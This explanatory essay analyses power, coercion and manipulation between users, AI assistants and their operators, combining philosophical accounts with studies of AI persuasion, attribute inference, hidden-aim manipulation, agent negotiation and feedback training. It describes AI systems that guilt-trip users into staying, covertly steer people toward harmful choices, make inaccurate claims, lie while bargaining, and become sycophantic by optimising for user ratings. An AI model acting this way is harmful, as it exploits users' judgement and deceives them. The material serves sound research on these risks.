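# Power asymmetries and subtle coercion between people and AI systems that influence each other

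## What do power, coercion and manipulation mean between people and AI systems?

People and AI systems change each other. People rate a system's answers, supply data for its next version, choose which products to pay for, and decide when to retrain a model or switch it off. AI systems advise people, keep them company and act on their behalf, and people adjust what they believe and how they work in response. A lasting relationship in which each side keeps responding to the other's changes is called mutual influence, or co-evolution.

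People and AI systems rarely have equal knowledge or ability. In an information asymmetry, one party knows more about the other, or about the matter at hand, than the other can find out. In a capability asymmetry, one party is far better at planning, persuading, producing or acting. Either asymmetry can let the stronger party get its way by pressure or trickery, and in a long relationship the pressure may never involve a threat. Philosophers and sociologists developed the vocabulary for such cases with robbers, employers, slave owners and husbands in mind, so it must be adapted somewhat before it applies to a chatbot and the company behind it.

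### Three parties

Suppose a freelance translator uses an AI assistant every working day. She asks it about contract clauses and awkward client emails, and sometimes about a quarrel with her sister. She pays a monthly fee and rates the answers with a thumbs up or down. The company trains the next version on her ratings and those of other users. Developers typically tune language models, the programs behind such assistants, to act in accordance with human preferences (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*).

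The three parties are the user, the AI system, and the operator, which is the company that trains or runs the system and sets what it is optimised for. In everyday speech, people merge the last two ("the chatbot wants me to upgrade"), which hides whose interest an influence serves.

Her ratings change the system. This benefits her as long as the answers she likes also do her good, and it benefits the operator as long as those answers keep her paying. Often both benefit, but she can give a thumbs up to a flattering reply about her sister that makes their quarrel worse. Her fee and her conversations benefit the operator directly, but they benefit her only through the service she gets in return. The system influences her through its advice, which benefits her when it is sound and the operator when it brings her back the next day. Most days it does both. The operator also chooses the system's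 training objectives, so it can influence her without communicating with her directly. Whether the system has interests of its own is a separate and much harder question.

### Power as dependence

The most usable account of power for this triangle is more than sixty years old. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people "powerful" in general, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He treated power as a property of a relation and derived it from need. A's dependence on B grows with how much A cares about goals that B helps A to reach. It shrinks as those goals become available elsewhere, once A has counted what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A:

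P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

There are two equations because each party usually depends on the other. A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Emerson left how the two factors in dependence combine as an empirical question, so the subtraction can at best rank relationships.

In this case, A is the operator and B is the translator. After two years, the assistant stores her glossaries and her clients' preferences, and she relies on it to meet her deadlines. Rival assistants lack that history, so her alternatives are worse than a price comparison suggests. The operator also depends on her for her fee and ratings, but it gets the same from a great many other people. Losing her would make almost no difference to it, so the operator has nearly all the advantage.

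Power in Emerson's sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do, so the absence of such demands is not evidence that A and B have equal power. Two parties with equal power may still have a great deal of control over each other if each badly needs the other.

Emerson identified four ways an unequal relationship can become balanced. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies, or find another source. The stronger party can come to care more about what the weaker one supplies, or can lose its own alternatives, which in practice takes a coalition. The translator can use only the first two on her own. To deprive the operator of alternatives, she needs other subscribers to leave with her.

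She might also change her own values so that compliance hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction and kept separate from all four. His example is a young woman who badly wants to date a man with other options and revises her moral views until his demands become bearable. This eases one painful demand but leaves her exposed to the next. A translator who stops minding that the company keeps her clients' letters has made the same adjustment. People who have adjusted in this way may not feel pressured, so asking them whether they do can fail to detect the pressure.

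### Coercion: threats and baselines

Coercion is one way of using power. The modern discussion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. the claim indicates that, if Q does the action, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it;
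4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do the action;
6. part of Q's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

Whether a proposal is coercive depends mostly on what happens if the person refuses. "Pay, or you get no holiday" has the same logical form as "pay, or I shoot", but only the second is robbery. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the consequence of refusing with a baseline situation. The proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not.

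Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", a phrase that covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The two differ in his best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave would rather not be beaten, the proposal is a threat.

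Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is still the standard reference, proposed a two-part test based on a moral baseline. First, the proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which Wertheimer often read as a threat to violate her rights. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in, which excludes wrongful but trivial threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed for several baselines and chose among them by what was at issue in the claim.

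Moralised accounts of this sort have a known problem. They imply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce, because the threat is legitimate. Kiener's *Coercion* reports that critics find this hard to believe. The problem seems tolerable for a customer and a company, because there we want to know whether the pressure was improper. A workable definition of coercion is therefore getting someone to comply by making refusal worse for them than it ought to be, usually by a threat.

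### Manipulation, domination and honest persuasion

Coercion, such as a threat, changes a person's options and works only if the person understands them, whereas manipulation interferes with that understanding. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". For example, the operator might discover that the translator tends to renew after a warm message late at night, and time its renewal notices accordingly. Every word in the notices may be true. Deception is a common tool of manipulation, but as London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence*, designs that steer users towards the company's preferred choice ("dark patterns") need not contain any false statement.

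Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Some count a blatant guilt trip as manipulation, even though it is done openly. The looser definition, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, *usually* without their noticing, allows for such cases. This makes it useful for discussing companion chatbots, whose pleas for a user to stay are also made openly.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit used "domination" to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses that power. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave. An operator that could change the price of the assistant, alter it or close it tomorrow, with no obligation to consider the translator's interests, dominates her in this sense even if it has treated her well for years. An enforceable contract or an easy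 way to leave might end the domination, but continued good treatment would not. London and Heidari define domination differently, as having enough control over a person's information or circumstances that she chooses what the dominating party wants, whatever her own values. They treat coercion, deception and exploitation as forms of it. Pettit's definition is more useful here because it lets us identify a danger before anyone has acted on it.

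Honest persuasion differs from all of these because the persuader is open about the aim, gives reasons or terms that the listener can check, and doesn't make refusing any worse for the listener than it was before. If the assistant tells the translator that an annual plan would save her money at her present rate of use, shows the calculation and drops the subject, that is honest persuasion, whether or not she agrees. If the company tells her that her glossaries will vanish unless she upgrades, that may be coercion. Timing the annual plan pitch for when she is too tired to do the calculation would be manipulation.

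### Subtle coercion

Often the user gets no message about vanishing glossaries but knows, or half knows, what they would lose by leaving. Subtle coercion is pressure of this sort, without an open threat, where the relationship itself has created something to lose by refusing or leaving.

Most theorists define coercion in a way that excludes such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation, and Kiener observes that almost everyone thinks coercion must come from a person or group, not from circumstances alone. But some cases are hard to exclude. Kiener cites scholars who argue that prison inmates may feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks or offers, and that this feeling can eventually amount to coercion. London and Heidari describe an older person who accepts unwanted monitoring because she knows that the relative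 who wants it could otherwise withdraw help. John Stuart Mill, writing about a marriage law that gave the husband everything his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him, saw some ground for treating her every act as done under coercion, even without a particular threat behind it.

By this reasoning, too many relationships could count as coercive. Leaving a good friend is hard too, but friendship is not coercion. An argument by the philosopher David Zimmerman helps here, although he made it about offers. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander work for very low pay, which is better than starving. Zimmerman held that the offer is coercive if the employer has been preventing people from building boats, because the fair comparison is with the life the islander could have had without that interference.

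The same thought separates subtle coercion from ordinary attachment. A loss from leaving counts as coercive to the extent that the stronger party produced it by blocking the alternatives or by withholding something it owed, such as a copy of the person's own records. Missing a pleasant voice in the evenings is a real loss, but by itself it isn't evidence of anything improper. It also doesn't help the operator's case that the user is better off than if she had never signed up. She may be well above that no-interaction baseline and still be open to pressure because her disagreement point, meaning her position if bargaining failed today, is very poor.

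In subtle coercion, one party depends on another in Emerson's sense, somebody has closed off the dependent party's alternatives, and the other party has a standing power to interfere at will, which Pettit called domination. Manipulation may have helped create the dependence, and the dependent party may since have grown comfortable with it through what Emerson called cost reduction.

### A companion's memory and a renewal notice

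The definitions are harder to apply in some cases. Suppose a widower has talked for two years to a companion app, a chatbot built for continuing personal conversation. The app stores what he tells it and uses it in its replies. When his subscription is about to lapse, the operator writes that it will permanently erase everything the app has stored about him unless he renews by Friday, and he pays.

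Most of Nozick's conditions for coercion clearly hold. The company wants to keep him from stopping his payments and tells him what will happen if he does. He believes it, and he pays partly to prevent the erasure. If he had left anyway, Nozick's account would count this only as attempted coercion. It remains unclear whether erasure is worse than the baseline.

If the app has always deleted lapsed accounts, erasure is what normally happens, and the company is offering to keep storing the memory for a fee. The same notice is a threat if the company used to keep lapsed accounts for free. This result is uncomfortable because any company could turn the threat into an offer by announcing the policy early enough. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who raised the opposite problem. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse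 off than they were, but he has only made them a worse offer.

Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. On this view, the notice coerces the widower because he would prefer to have the memory kept free of charge. But most people would also prefer free electricity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Gorr's criterion makes an ordinary warning to customers who do not pay their bills coercive.

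The electricity company is also a good comparison for Wertheimer's test. Just as it owes nobody free power, the operator owes nobody free conversation. But a man has some claim to the record of what he confided over two years. If he can download it, losing the service leaves him no worse off than he ought to be, and he has an alternative to paying. If the operator refuses him a copy, the notice passes the first part of the test. Whether it passes the second part depends on his situation. A man whose companion is his chief confidant may have no reasonable choice but to pay, while a bored subscriber who receives the same notice has a reasonable alternative. London and Heidari take a similar view. They count a threat as coercive when the threatener has no independent right to impose the loss, and they warn that firms controlling services people depend on could extract concessions by threatening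 to lock them out.

On Zimmerman's view, the notice would coerce, even as an offer, if the company blocks a better alternative, for instance by making the memory impossible to move to a rival app. Joel Feinberg required no such interference. In Kiener's summary of Feinberg's view, an offer coerces when it leaves someone "no choice" but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, even if the person making the offer did not cause the predicament. Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. By that standard, whether the notice coerces depends on the depth of the widower's attachment.

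The accounts disagree because they look at different facts: the company's past habits, what it owes, what it blocks, and how much the loss would hurt. The moral baseline seems the most defensible, partly because the company cannot shift it by rewriting its terms and because it does not treat every painful price as coercion. It also gives us something to check, which is whether he can take the record of his conversations with him. But if he values getting replies from something that draws on those conversations, downloading them as a text file does little for him until another system can use it.

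### Can a system without intentions coerce?

In the renewal case, a company wrote the notice. In a variant, the widower mentions cancelling, and the chatbot generates a reply about how lonely it will be without him. No employee drafted or approved the reply. Has anything coerced or manipulated him?

A natural objection is that coercion must be intentional. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, divides Nozick's conditions for coercion between the coercer and the person coerced. The coercer's conditions are mental ones. The coercer must be aware of making the threat, intend to change what the other person does, and believe the threat will work. The objector says that a program that produces likely text meets none of these conditions. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation also presupposes that someone is using the technology on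 someone else.

The premise about the program is disputable. On dispositional theories, to intend something is to be disposed to act in certain ways, and Ward notes that such theories would ascribe intentions to some AI systems. Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we can attribute beliefs and goals to a system whenever doing so usefully describes its behaviour. Other researchers deny that language models could have mental states even in principle, and Ward finds the overall evidence on AI personhood inconclusive. It would be unwise to delay protecting the widower until that debate is settled.

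One reply to the objection defines coercion by its effect on the person's options, regardless of the coercer's mind. Nozick's account partly encourages this. Anderson, who wants theorists to give the coercer more attention, observes that the account depends mainly on its conditions for the coerced person, and that a child with a toy water pistol could satisfy its conditions for the coercer. But a flood that closes the only road out of a village also removes options, and nobody thinks that floods coerce. The test should therefore also require that the pressure depend on what the person does and persist because it secures compliance, which excludes floods. The pleading reply meets these requirements if it appears when the widower tries to leave and stops when he stays, and if training preserved such replies because users who received them stayed. It then works as a guilt trip does, whether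 or not anything intends it.

The other reply is that only the operator coerces. London and Heidari give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program carries out a function that its owner uses to force the payment, and the owner is the coercer. This account fits the renewal notice well, and it fits Anderson's point that coercers usually have to take steps to acquire their power and make it known, as a company does when it builds the app, holds the servers and writes the terms. It fits the unscripted plea less well, because a company that trained its system on ratings and renewals may not have known what it was encouraging. The company can be blamed for failing to check, and for keeping the money once it had checked, but the failure to check is closer to negligence than to coercion.

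The two replies are compatible if they answer different questions. Kiener reports that Mitchell Berman denied that a single concept of coercion serves every context, and distinguished coercion as wrongful interference from coercion that invalidates consent. Whether the widower genuinely consented to the renewal depends mostly on the options he had, so the effects test suits that question. Deciding who wronged him and who should be held responsible requires identifying an agent, and at present the operator is the only uncontroversial candidate.

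### The powers on each side

People's power over AI systems calls for similar caution. Emerson defined power as the capacity to overcome resistance, and a system without goals offers none. People control such a system by switching it off, as they would a lamp. Being able to switch a system off gives people leverage over it, meaning that they can withhold something it needs or penalise it, only if the system adapts its behaviour across many settings to achieve coherent goals. This condition is one of Ward's two statements of what agency requires. Money and data already give people leverage over operators. In the table, "who can use it" often names the operator even where ordinary speech would name the machine or the public.

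| Direction | Power | Who can use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over AI systems | Shutdown | The operator, or a state that orders it; a user can only stop using the system | Other people's reliance on the system |
| People over AI systems | Retraining | The operator; users have a small say through ratings | One person's ratings count for little among many |
| People over AI systems | Withholding money | Users and business customers | Weak alone, strong when many leave together |
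| People over AI systems | Withholding data | Users, where settings or the law allow | Other users' data can replace it |
| AI systems over people | Advice, and selection of what a person sees | The system, as the operator has trained it | The person's ability to check elsewhere |
| AI systems over people | Emotional pull | The system; the operator profits from it | Other company in the person's life |
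| AI systems over people | Stored knowledge of the person | The system in its replies; the operator controls the store | Rights to copy, move or delete the record |
| AI systems over people | Action on the person's behalf | The system, within the access the person has granted | Permissions, and review before the action takes effect |
| AI systems over people | Withdrawal of the service | The operator | Rival services, contracts and law |

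## What can AI systems know and do that the people they deal with cannot match?

The translator's assistant has her glossaries because she uploaded them. It may also be able to infer her age, her income and whether she lives alone, which she hasn't told it. She has no comparable way to find out what the company has instructed the assistant to do. The assistant may be better than she is at winning arguments, and if it negotiates for her, it may do better or worse than the other side's assistant. Researchers have tested each of these advantages, mostly since 2023.

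### What a system can infer about a person

People give away facts about themselves without meaning to. Complaining about traffic on a particular bridge reveals roughly where someone lives, and mentioning a cartoon they remember from primary school reveals roughly how old they are. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer such facts from ordinary text. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers used 520 Reddit profiles that annotators had labelled with the writer's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. They gave a model each writer's comments and asked it to name these attributes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, was right on its first guess 84.6% of the time.

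People can make the same inferences, as the survey points out, and the annotators presumably did so when they labelled the profiles. The model's advantage is speed and cost. An investigator might spend an evening on one stranger, whereas a company could run the prompt on every customer. The 84.6% figure probably overstates how well GPT-4 would do with guarded writers, because annotators can only label a profile that contains clues. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and two years of private conversation contain far more clues than a page of public comments.

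Staab and colleagues also found that neither anonymising the text nor the safety training models had at the time prevented the inferences. They warned about chatbots that draw out personal information through apparently harmless questions. Being cautious gives users little protection, because they would have to know which questions could reveal such information.

Assistants that keep notes from earlier conversations also risk leaking private information to other people. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for such leaks by having a language model read one outgoing message and make up to three guesses at a private attribute of the writer. The model doesn't see the writer's stored memories or the task behind the message. A guess counts only if it names the private fact behind a request, such as an illness or a religion, and not just the need for a lift or a special meal. Suppose the translator asks her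 assistant to postpone a deadline, and it includes a detail from its notes about her medical treatment. Her client might then guess the diagnosis, even though the message never mentions it.

### What the person can find out in return

The translator sees the assistant's replies and little else. Operators usually put instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and the user normally cannot read them. A company could include a sales target in these instructions.

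She knows even less about how the company trained the model, and specialists are not much better off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several companies, but the researchers could not observe each company's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation. Two of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believed to be the same size. When told to argue a political case, the later version shifted opinions by 3.5 percentage points more than the earlier one, while the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. A customer would have seen the same product name in both months. The researchers could measure the difference in persuasiveness because their experiment had nearly 20,000 participants,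 which no customer has.

Researchers have built a tool that shows users a chatbot's otherwise hidden assumptions about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel beside it. The panel shows the chatbot's current estimates of the user's demographic attributes, with a confidence from 0 to 100% for each, and updates as the conversation goes on. The user can also set an attribute by hand. If she sets gender to "male", the chatbot treats that as certain and rewrites its answer, and she sees an alert that the answer has changed.

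This lets her test whether an answer depends on what the system has inferred about her. The translator could ask what to charge a new client, switch the gender setting, and see whether the recommended fee goes up. She could not do that by reading a privacy policy. But the panel covers only a few demographic attributes and by default shows only the likeliest value of each, so it would not show her that the assistant had instructions to sell her the annual plan. Correcting a wrong guess may also give the operator accurate information about her.

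### Persuasion against expert humans

Skill at persuasion is easier to compare than knowledge, because researchers can give a person and an AI system the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

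The AI systems were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. Their human rivals ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants in the researchers' earlier persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The top performers in every group except the ordinary workers won prizes of up to £1,000.

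| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
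| The same debaters after coaching (43) | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters read the AI's instructions, practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. After allowing for luck, the researchers found no individual in any group who beat the AI average.

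The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

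The rules may explain some of the gap. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its canvassers prepared paragraphs to paste. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they spoke with, so we don't know whether an AI system would do better than a trusted friend or a family doctor.

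Participants give up nothing when they change a rating, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for that charity in earlier years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference between the persuaders is large, but donors sacrificed very little because they were giving away a windfall.

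Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A single conversation with a persuasive AI therefore has little lasting effect. But the translator talks to her assistant every working day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

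Most of this is persuasion, since the AI systems argued for a position and gave reasons. But honest persuasion requires reasons the listener can check, and 37 claims in 14 minutes is too fast for a listener to check. Participants could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. An operator that knew this and trained its system to make many claims regardless of their truth would be manipulating people by exploiting a weakness in their judgement.

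### Facts, personal targeting and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested what makes an AI system more persuasive, using a similar before-and-after design with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political campaigners favour, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

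Chatbots also became more persuasive when paired with a second model trained to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for models released for anyone to modify. It also raised one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation with a modest budget could therefore build a chatbot nearly as persuasive as a much larger company's.

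Personal targeting added much less. Models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one. On questions of public policy, general facts helped models persuade people far more than facts about the listener did. This matters because many people fear that an AI system that knows them well will be able to talk them into anything.

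I would not extend that result to every kind of influence.

The models in these experiments had about a dozen facts about each person, whereas the widower's companion app has two years of confidences. Strangers can also use the same political arguments on everybody, which is less true of arguments about whether to cancel a subscription or forgive a sister. Earlier findings conflict too. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

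Some of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

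The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. If false claims don't add to persuasiveness, an operator could in principle make its system more accurate without making it less convincing. The operator would have to check accuracy deliberately, because measuring persuasion alone would not reveal inaccurate claims.

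### Assistants with hidden aims

Political questions rarely have an agreed right answer, so a change of opinion does not show that anyone was harmed. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used decisions with four options, one of which was clearly best. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The harmful purchases included a pre-order product with hardly any reviews and a cheap device whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. The harmful responses to emotional problems included withdrawal and self-blame.

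Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. One had instructions to help. Another had hidden instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

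Participants switched to a harmful purchase in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of tactics barely changed how often people switched.

Few participants seem to have realised they were being manipulated. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the genuinely helpful one. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. The tactics therefore made the manipulation more conspicuous but not noticeably more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten mentioned such signs. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives,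 so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

This is manipulation, since the assistant had a concealed aim that was bad for the person. However, the choices were hypothetical, so participants lost no money or friendships. The products also had no brand names, so participants could not rely on what they knew about the manufacturer. The experiment did not include a salesman who openly admitted to earning a commission on the bad fitness tracker, and he might have swayed people just as much. It therefore shows that an assistant with a harmful aim serves people worse than one that tries to help, but not how much of the damage comes from concealing the aim.

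*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, comes closer to separating manipulation from ordinary one-sided advice. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. The rest read a set of cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on an investment.

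The model's influence depended heavily on the subject. In finance, both versions changed minds more often than the cards, and more people put bonus money into their chosen strategy. On public policy, both versions shifted beliefs and increased people's willingness to sign a petition, but not their donations. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that participants already leaned towards. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

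Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies on public policy when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. More manipulation did not reliably bring more influence. On policy, replies written with and without those instructions were about equally effective, although in finance the manipulative replies did better at strengthening existing beliefs. People tended to change their minds less when replies appealed to fear and guilt, and more when replies disparaged opponents. These last findings are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also used a language model to identify the techniques, which did well on clear cases but agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones.

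The rates of 30.3% and 8.8% are evidence that a model will manipulate when instructed to, and sometimes without instruction. The changes in belief and behaviour are weaker evidence of manipulation because, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary arguments in the same conversations could have caused them. Those changes are also not evidence of harm, since the model might have been steering someone towards the safer fund.

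In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants put ordinary questions to an assistant with an undisclosed incentive and learned about the incentive only afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation, and uses the change in people's beliefs to judge whether the warning helps. This kind of test could show how much of an assistant's influence depends on concealment. Researchers wrote the hidden aim in all of these trials, but a system might also learn manipulative habits from its users' ratings.

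### Bargaining through unequal agents

A person who delegates a negotiation to an AI agent may never see the conversation in which they lose out. If the translator's assistant agrees her rates with a client's assistant, her income depends partly on which assistant negotiates better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again.

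The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees did not know about this difference or which of the four markets would count. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

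In the mixed markets, people with the stronger agent, Opus, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The 44 items that each model sold once went for $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them. Across all 782 sales in the four markets, having Opus earned a seller an estimated $2.68 more and saved a buyer an estimated $2.45. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of that. Some gaps were much wider. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

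Giving an agent tougher instructions did not help. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. A person with a weak agent may therefore be unable to compensate by telling it to try harder. The evidence is mixed, however. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed. It also reports that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached conclusions similar to its own about the effect of model size.

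Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear because they lean towards Opus. With only 28 people, a real preference could easily look like chance.

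The trial was also gentler than a real market would be. The participants were colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, and no company was trying to profit from them. People carried out only the deals from a market in which everybody had Opus, so no one actually lost money to a better agent. Even so, an agent with no apparent instruction to deceive told another it had been slow to reply because of "moving into my new place".

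A person can suffer a loss of this kind without being persuaded or manipulated. The owner of the bike might be content with $38 for something broken. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets in its survey, so they could make a comparison that ordinary sellers can't. Outside an experiment, an operator whose agents handle thousands of similar sales is best placed to make that comparison.

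## How can a system learn to manipulate the people it learns from?

A system that learns from people's ratings can become manipulative without any hidden instructions, partly because its answers can change the people who rate them.

### Training on ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers first train a base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, several reward signals score each response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company decides how much each signal counts.

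Some of these scores come from paid annotators and some from users who click a thumbs up or down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies like user ratings because they cost nothing, track satisfaction and therefore revenue, and let a model adapt to individual tastes. User ratings also carry a risk that annotators' ratings mostly do not, because a user's own messages contain many clues about the person who will rate the answer, whereas a model usually knows nothing about the annotator.

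A thumbs up from the translator updates the model in the same way whether the answer was correct, flattered her, or hid a mistake. Flattery can spread without anyone intending it or the model planning it. Some responses happen to flatter, those get slightly better ratings, and training makes them more common.

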